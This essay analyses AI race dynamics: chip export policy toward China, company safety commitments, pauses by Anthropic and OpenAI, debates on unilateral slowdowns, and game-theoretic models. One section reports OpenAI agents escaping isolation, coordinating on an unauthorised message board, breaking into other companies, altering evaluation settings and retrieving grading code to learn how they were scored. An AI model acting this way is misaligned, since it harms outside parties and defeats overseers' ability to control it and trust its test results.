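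Chinese scholars had read Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in much the same way. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argued that compulsory testing would change little for Anthropic, which already tests its models, but would burden smaller rivals and open-source developers. The paper also noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and argued that a proposal meant to protect all of humanity would have applied everywhere.

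These critics objected to the chip controls and the American lead, but none argued that China should develop AI as fast as possible. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

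Graylin came back from the same conference less impressed. He found that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, and that the laboratories rarely treat losing control of AI as a priority. Some developers argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because laboratories short of compute are more likely to skimp on safety work. His contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. A government can praise cooperation without giving anything up, so Xi's speech is weak evidence that China would slow down. The hostile replies in September are equally weak evidence that it wouldn't, because Amodei's plan would have left China at a lasting disadvantage.

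### Would China build it anyway?

If the United States alone stopped for several years, Chinese companies would probably build more capable AI than any that exists today, even without a national plan for superintelligence. They want AI that can do human work, customers would pay for it, and the government would have little reason to stop them. The premise therefore holds for a halt of that kind, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about Beijing's intentions does little to weaken it.

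Whether China would overtake the United States during a smaller slowdown depends on how fast Chinese companies can advance without American models to learn from. If that speed is a quarter of today's American pace, the United States could halve its own speed and stay ahead. If it is three quarters, the same slowdown would end the American lead in less than a year and a half. Nobody has measured that speed, so officials who say that any delay would let China win are relying on an assumption about it.

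The word "anyway" also implies that China would continue even if both countries had agreed to stop and each could check on the other. Nothing in China's plans or spending supports that. Bessent's prediction that "the Chinese won't pause" may turn out to be right, but Washington had not proposed a pause to Beijing when he made it.

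## What companies and governments did when profit and caution conflicted

Eight months before Bessent said that the Chinese wouldn't pause, his government made it easier for them to buy American AI chips. Actions like this can be better evidence of motive than speeches, but only when different motives would have led to different actions.

Suppose a company racing out of fear would restrict a dangerous model 60% of the time, and a company racing for profit would do so 50% of the time, because customers and courts punish recklessness. Seeing a company restrict such a model should then multiply the odds that it is racing out of fear by only 1.2. Even an expensive sacrifice is weak evidence of a company's motive if it also earns goodwill.

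| Decision | Fear of rivals predicts | Greed predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell a rival country its scarcest input | Refuse | Sell |
| Whether to keep a promise to pause alone | Drop it, but offer to pause if rivals do | Drop it before it costs anything |
| Whether to serve customers controlled by a rival country | Turn them away | Serve them, unless refusing brings in more elsewhere |
| Whether to hold back a model that can break into computers | Keep pace with rivals | Release it, unless lawsuits or lost trust would cost more |
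| What to do after calling for a joint slowdown | Keep going until rivals agree | Keep going |

The chip sales best distinguish self-protection from greed. In the company cases, either motive would usually lead to much the same behaviour, though some of those cases show that companies can slow down alone more easily than they claim.

### Nvidia's chips for China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, and Washington had restricted such chips since 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change, and Nvidia agreed to give the government a quarter of the proceeds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

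The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, used to refuse sales of advanced chips to China by default. In January 2026 it began to judge each application separately. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that sales to China not delay any American order, and it limits China to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive. Buyers must screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. The government collects a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the country.

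Chris McGuire, a former official quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, thought the sales ended the policy of keeping as large a lead as possible. He said the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. He estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

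By 11 May, Nvidia and its competitor AMD had applied to sell even more, over 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, to companies with Chinese ties, and the bureau had approved 879,868, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On McGuire's figures, the approved chips alone would have raised China's additions by nearly 60%. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

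### Is dependence an advantage?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, as saying that controlled chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put the idea more bluntly in 2025, when the administration allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

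The argument for selling American chips to China is serious. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips can't easily move it to Huawei's. Each chip Nvidia sells in China also takes a sale from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less money to improve its own chips. And a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if Washington cuts off the supply. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that banning American chips speeds up China's progress by encouraging Chinese companies to invent replacements.

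Trump also decided that the sales carried little risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. But as the names indicate, Huawei's system needs 384 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's, which matters because China has trouble making enough chips.

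The two official arguments also weaken each other. If Huawei's chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's H200s, China would lose little if Washington cut off the supply, so dependence gives Washington little leverage. If Huawei's chips are much worse, Washington does gain leverage, but the H200s also give Chinese AI companies real help. The arguments are consistent only if the main aim was to take Huawei's customers. Sacks supported that plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

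Chinese officials understood the plan's purpose. Lutnick's remark about addiction had so angered them that they told developers not to buy the H20. Four days after Trump's announcement about the H200, Sacks said of China, "They're rejecting our chips." In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing let in the first deliveries in August but required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

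Kessler has pressed his staff in recent months to approve chip sales to China quickly, sometimes over the objections of other departments, according to a report in The Information that Stanciuc summarises. If the government had sold chips only to make China dependent on them, it would have had good reason to reconsider once China refused. His push looks more like helping Nvidia than weakening Huawei. The government's own share of the sales is too small to explain much. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, so a 25% charge would have raised about $600 million.

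A motive other than fear or greed, the wish for good relations with Beijing, probably mattered too. In November Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" between the United States and China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

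Whatever their motives, officials who expected AI to permanently decide the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to sell these chips. The administration treated a pause as unthinkable, though it accepted the sale of H200s. A pause would give China time to catch up, and the chips give it the means. Making a rival dependent takes many years, so it is a sensible aim only in a long commercial contest. Beijing's limits on imports suggest it expects a long contest too. If both governments are right, a few months' delay for safety would harm the United States much less than Bessent and Johnson claimed.

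### Where the controls stand

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. By then, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

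The licensing policy remains in place, and Washington still bans sales of the most advanced American chips to China. In mid-November it also acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify their users, and exporters face extra licensing requirements for five countries from which chips might be diverted, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau issued it.

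The government therefore had more than one motive. Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, but on 20 November he too said that the older chips needed no further restrictions. Some members of Congress want tighter controls, including a power for Congress to review licences.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

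Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, so the results were weak grounds for persuading other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report found that security against the most capable states' best efforts was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

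The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to following the stricter industry-wide standard when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A company in an assurance game would make this offer, but so could a greedy one, because the offer requires no sacrifice until rivals accept the same limits.

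Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies the change by the danger that less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up its promise because of what rivals might do, before they had forced it to choose. That can be prudent, but a company that wanted to drop the promise before it required any sacrifice could have done the same. Either way, rivals have learned not to rely much on such promises. Anthropic is proud that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and they could copy its retreat just as easily.

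The gap between the two sets of standards better shows what Anthropic thinks competition prevents. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, the industry-wide standard would make it unlikely that even such a team could steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards. On its own, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations. Better security costs money and slows researchers down, so fear of rivals explains the security part of the gap fairly well.

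It explains another part less well. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls or monitoring that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing its internal rules on using models. Anthropic's own plan relies on keeping comprehensive logs and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Tighter limits on its executives might be inconvenient, but they seem unlikely to lose Anthropic many customers.

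### Customers Anthropic turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it doesn't sell. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that authoritarian governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the executive also expected some of the business to go to competitors.

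If the loss was $200–300 million a year, it equaled 4–7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A company that cared only about that year's sales wouldn't have made that sacrifice. But Anthropic could afford it. In the same week it announced that it had raised $13 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The ban also pleased American officials worried about China, and it hindered companies that might copy Anthropic's models and undercut its prices.

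The ban is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's concern about China is more than talk, especially compared with Nvidia's long campaign to sell there. But it does little to show that Anthropic would slow down, because turning away Chinese companies also helps anyone who wants to stay ahead of China, whether out of fear or ambition.

### Models held back over hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales by letting only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The restriction also spared Anthropic the lawsuits that would have followed if criminals had used the model, and it impressed the government.

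A company can hold back a release without slowing down, though, because it can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. A restricted release can therefore cost a company revenue while protecting its lead.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some capability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The method suits a company that publishes its models' weights, because users can remove a model's refusals far more easily than they can add knowledge that was left out of its training data.

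Moonshot may have had selfish reasons for weakening its model. Most customers don't need a model that attacks computers, and Chinese officials had been considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Moonshot also gave up little, since the previous model had scored only 33%. Still, people who argue for racing assume that rivals will be careless, and here a Chinese rival weakened its best model to limit misuse. This decision doesn't outweigh Chinese laboratories' poor record on publishing safety tests, but people who cite that record should take the decision into account.

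OpenAI also changed its plans at the start of October, when it decided to scrap its rollout of a model called Astra over safety concerns, according to *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). If the cancelled rollout involved an earlier version of the same model, OpenAI's caution delayed the release by a matter of weeks.

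### OpenAI stops training

The Hugging Face break-in led to the closest thing to a unilateral slowdown by a frontier AI company. OpenAI's agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring their security test.

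According to Axios, Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. If OpenAI had thought any delay would be fatal, it would have kept training while it investigated.

But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. By its own account, five agents had also run commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. No company would want to train its next model on machines that its last one had tampered with. OpenAI also risked being sued, and in November California did sue, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

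So the pause isn't good evidence that OpenAI puts safety before profit, but it is better evidence against the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI did stop, and in the autumn it was still releasing some of the world's strongest models. Altman said that OpenAI had helped write "Pacing the Frontier", the petition whose signatories said that competition kept every company from slowing unilaterally. That may well be true of a year-long slowdown, but OpenAI had just shown that a company could pause briefly on its own after an accident.

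### After the September calls

Critics had heard similar warnings before Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed slowing down in September. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within one fortnight around the start of June, both companies had warned about the speed of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed papers to sell shares.

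AI shares fell after the September calls, and the talk of pacing worried some start-ups that buy the companies' models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, didn't expect investors to mind unless the companies gave up their share sales, stopped increasing their use of compute and stopped training new models. He said "that's not what they're saying", as quoted by Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*.

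Anthropic has done none of the three. It delayed its share sale from October to November, apparently because of market conditions, and then raised a record sum. It released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month. In the 11 months to August, it agreed to buy $517 billion of compute, which would draw 14.8 gigawatts. Mowshowitz later read its prospectus and put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures may not count the same things, but there is no sign that Anthropic cut back.

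OpenAI met the first of Luria's conditions. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, *Fortune* published an interview in which Altman called a share sale "ill-advised" for now. If concern about safety was his main reason, his caution was expensive. Dotan and colleagues wrote that Altman had been "spinning" the delay as a response to safety concerns rather than to problems in the business. They also noted reports that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year, which would have supported Altman's explanation. But OpenAI's third-quarter revenue fell well short of that rate, and investors soon pushed down the price of its private funding round. Those results gave OpenAI good reason to avoid the stock market even if its models were safe.

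Google doesn't seem to have slowed down either. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored higher than its usual rate of improvement would predict, and attributed this to more compute and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Musk's SpaceX had already sold its shares in June, so his endorsement didn't put a share sale at risk.

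None of this shows that the four men were insincere. They had called for companies to slow down together, and a company afraid of its rivals would keep going until they agreed to slow down too. New models are also slow to reflect a change in intentions, and the companies had probably begun training their November releases before September. Buying compute does not commit a company to training faster either, since it can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research.

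The terms of the compute contracts would be better evidence of a company's intentions than the contracts' size. A company that expected a joint slowdown would want the right to buy less if a law limited training, because otherwise it would have to keep paying for chips it no longer needed. Negotiating that right wouldn't help rivals, and neither would letting outside evaluators work inside the company, so fear of being overtaken can't explain a refusal to do either. A company that called for a slowdown mainly for the publicity would have little reason to take these steps.

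## Whether one company could slow down first

Anthropic slowed one part of its work without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

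*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company that postpones one training run can keep doing research in the meantime. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

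### The case against stopping alone

Around the start of November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called "Against SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA think that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue, and that its worried employees should quit whatever their jobs. They also want worried countries to ban or heavily restrict AI, even if they expect rival countries to continue. Alexander complains that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

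Alexander himself wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
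2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

If the careful companies stop now, or their careful employees leave, there may be nobody to carry this out. Decker (2026) supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker repeats the familiar argument that a company needs a lead to take safety measures, and adds that it also needs some market power.

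A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used a numerical example to show the danger of leaving the race to less careful rivals. In the example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. With three evenly matched companies, the overall chance is about 67%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 60%. A pause would then be worthwhile only if it made the other two companies careful enough to raise their chance of success above 67%. Alexander and his critics disagree mostly about whether a pause could have that effect.

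Buterin also objects to Plan C in principle, because he thinks it is equivalent to openly trying to dominate AI. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous technology first. Alexander used to argue for methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, and racing isn't one of them, because any company can do it.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he would prefer a mutual pause, or failing that a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he wouldn't ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead compares the race to a scenario in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first,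 promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward those citizens or arrest them.

Alexander's comparison leaves out that a company's AI might escape and harm the company itself, whereas a country's own missiles rarely harm that country. Pace's comparison assumes a government able to arrest both groups, and Alexander would welcome such a government. Neither comparison shows what a company should do when no government acts.

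Plan C also saves the pause for the end, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a reason to doubt that timing. Its formulas imply that if every company paused for a month at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 72%. The same pause after 15 months would reduce it only to 74%. An early pause helps more because its safety lessons protect every later model, and because the models in use during a late pause are dangerous. But Gan assumes that researchers learn as much in a month from weak models as from strong ones. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn too little about later dangers from early models, as Amodei did about the 2023 proposal, has a reason to prefer a later pause.

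### A pause with a way back

On 3 November Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea and admitting it only deep into his essay. Alexander had once made fun of a similar mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. In that piece, a supporter proposes that China and the United States pause together, and an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone.

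In Irving's version, the company stops all frontier training runs, and perhaps also its small-scale research on new capabilities. It moves the people who did that work to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. The company decides for itself what counts as pausing, based on its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can adapt the definition later if other companies or countries want to join.

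This answers much of Alexander's case, because the company keeps its safety researchers and revenue and has a plan in case the race continues. His objection still holds in part, because a failed pause uses up some of the lead that Plan C needs.

Irving also disputes that a company would more readily promise to pause if others pause than promise to pause alone. In theory it should, because any company willing to pause alone would also pause alongside others, as would some that refuse to go first. But a company that makes a conditional promise has to act on evidence about its rivals, which Irving expects to be ambiguous and to depend on game theory. He doesn't think companies tend to act on evidence like that. If Google stopped its largest training runs but continued smaller experiments, for example, Anthropic would have to decide whether that counted as a pause, whether Google would keep it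 up, and whether other companies had to join too. To pause alone, Anthropic would only have to decide what to do about its own work. If every company makes a conditional promise, each can also wait for another to pause first.

Vague conditional promises are still easy to get, and Hassabis gave one at the World Economic Forum, but a promise precise enough to take effect may be hard to get. Irving's own plan has a related difficulty, because the company that pauses must judge whether others have followed. But if it can't tell, it can resume training after a few weeks, whereas companies that wait for clear evidence before they stop may never stop.

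Resuming training after a pause may not be simple. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. Both discuss AI development as a whole. If only one company stopped, its rivals would keep investors interested in AI, but the company would need its own researchers and investors to be patient. Anthropic has larger reserves than OpenAI, so it could afford to wait longer.

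### Why others might follow

A pause could persuade people that the danger is real, because a company that didn't believe in it would be unlikely to give up so much. Lifland hopes that an American pause would have this effect on China. But it is often hard to tell what a pause shows. OpenAI paused training after a break-in by its own agents, so the company had urgent reasons to stop that its rivals didn't share. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, which makes it a clearer sign of caution but gives rivals no new evidence of danger.

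Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic has given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another thought an employee would expose Anthropic if it were faking.

A company that slowed down would probably persuade more people if it published what had alarmed it, so that its rivals' engineers could look for the same problem in their own models. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it gave the public only a vague reason, and he was back within days.

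Rivals might also slow down because they would no longer have the company's new models to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to lead on safety, it induces others to race too. If Anthropic stopped, followers would have no new Anthropic models to distil, and their executives would have one less competitor to worry about. The effect would be large only if Anthropic were well ahead, because followers can copy OpenAI and Google instead while those companies keep releasing models of similar quality.

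A company that had already stopped would be a more convincing advocate for a law, because Sacks could hardly tell it to go first. It would also have a strong commercial reason to lobby for a law that kept rivals from overtaking it. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander expects SURA to harm even the chances of a global pause, whereas Mowshowitz thinks people who leave AI companies and raise the alarm help. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, several times as long as one American company's usual lead over another. A company could help get such a law passed and still have to resume training long before the law restrained anyone.

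The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn give another reason to expect rivals to respond. If one company can "convincingly commit" to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The race then becomes safer, and every company can end up better off.

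The condition is hard to meet, and Irving's pause doesn't clearly meet it. A company that says it will resume if nobody follows hasn't committed itself to going slowly. Its rivals would have a different reason to slow down, because the first company will speed up again if they don't. That is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back because the other would match any acceleration. A binding promise relieves the pressure on rivals but lets them take advantage of the company that made it. A temporary pause protects that company better, but rivals may wait for it to end. Anthropic would find a binding promise especially hard to make because it has already dropped one promise to pause.

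### How far rivals would slow

In Gan's model, most of the race's speed comes from the contest for a prize. Gan estimates how two companies would respond if a third held back. All three start by spending 50% of their compute on capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. One company then commits to a lower share, and each of the other two chooses the share that suits it best.

| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three adopt its share | Part of the common rule's benefit it achieves alone |
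|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the share that would maximize the three companies' joint profits. Even when one company almost abandons the race, its rivals still spend 35% of their compute on research. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from one in three to nearly one in two. This gives it more to lose in a catastrophe, so it slows a little, but it still has to beat the other rival.

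Most of the improvement comes from the company that holds back. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. This depends on Gan's assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. If customers and researchers left the restrained company for its rivals, some of the danger would move to those rivals.

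A small cut might achieve even less. When one company slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would have without winning, where *N* is the number of companies. For three companies the threshold is 3, which is the size of prize Gan assumes, so the rivals wouldn't react. For four it is 8, and with Gan's prize they would want to speed up. The Chicago economists' conclusion that rivals should slow down therefore depends on details of the market that nobody has measured.

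The company may lose less by restraint than these weak responses suggest. By Gan's payoff formula, cutting its research share to 5% would lower its expected payoff by only about 4%, because a better chance of survival nearly makes up for a worse chance at the prize. Cutting the share to 0.06% would lower the payoff by about a fifth. A company that saw no danger would expect to lose about 31% from the cut to 5%, so restraint could credibly signal that a company believes in the danger, though not that it is right. The 4% figure assumes that the company can keep paying its bills.

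### What the first mover gives up

Suppose a company has a lead of *L* months and stops completely for *w* months, while its rivals advance at a fraction *v* of today's speed. When it starts again, its lead is

*L* − *vw*.

For example, a company might begin three months ahead of two equally placed rivals, with each month of lead raising its odds against either one by about 8%, as in Gan's main calculation. Before it stops, it would have a 39% chance of winning the prize.

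| Length of the pause | Rivals continue at full speed | Rivals slow to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months ahead, 36% | 2.25 months ahead, 37% |
| 3 months | Level, 33% | 1.5 months ahead, 36% |
| 6 months | 3 months behind, 29% | Level, 33% |
| 12 months | 9 months behind, 20% | 3 months behind, 29% |

A company that waits at most six weeks for its rivals to slow down risks about 3 percentage points of its chance of winning the race, while one that waits a year for rivals who never slow down loses about half its chance. The losses would be smaller if the company kept doing research during the pause, as Anthropic is doing. They would be larger if AI did so much of the research that a rival could use a small lead to pull further ahead. A company with no lead would fall behind immediately.

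If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google continued, the lead would go to another American company rather than to China. Bessent's argument against a national pause therefore hardly applies to a pause by one company.

### Signs that it isn't working

A company that wants the option of resuming should decide before it stops what would make it do so. Several observations would suggest that the attempt was failing:

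- Rivals have seen the company's evidence of danger and still begin new frontier training runs on their usual schedule.
- Rivals recruit the researchers it moved to safety work, or win over its largest customers.
- Congress schedules no vote on a limit that would bind everyone, or officials treat the pause as a chance for other companies to get ahead.
- The company's own researchers make no progress on the problem it stopped to solve.

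New releases in the first few months wouldn't show whether rivals had also paused, because they would have begun training those models before the pause. New training runs would be better evidence, but companies can keep them secret. A company with a three-month lead might therefore have to decide whether to resume before it knew whether anyone had followed. It could ask its rivals to let outside evaluators, whom Anthropic already admits, confirm that they hadn't started another run. A rival that wanted to slow down would have little reason to refuse.

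## Rules for companies that would weaken the reason to race

A company that pauses alone can only hope its rivals will follow. Rules could give rivals better reasons to pause. Inspectors who can spot secret training runs would ease the fear of being overtaken. Making the winner share its gains, or pay for the harm it causes, would weaken the greed motive. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would bind every company at once, so none would have to trust the others to slow down.

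### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Every frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about speed. A team from an outside organisation such as METR would have much the same access as an employee. It would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training methods and finished models. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

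Evaluators who watch the training itself could shorten the time a company can race in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of that time can determine whether pacing lasts. But the duties Amodei lists mostly concern safety. A nervous rival wants to know whether a company has started a training run it said it wouldn't start, so the evaluators would also need permission to report that.

Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the state, which can order a bank to change its practices, while METR could only report what it saw. Even state supervisors can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

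Governments can also require companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, makes the largest developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries may help California respond to a danger, but they are confidential, so OpenAI can't use them to learn how far ahead Anthropic is.

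### Paying for the harm and sharing the prize

Liability makes a company take into account some of the losses its speed imposes on others. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

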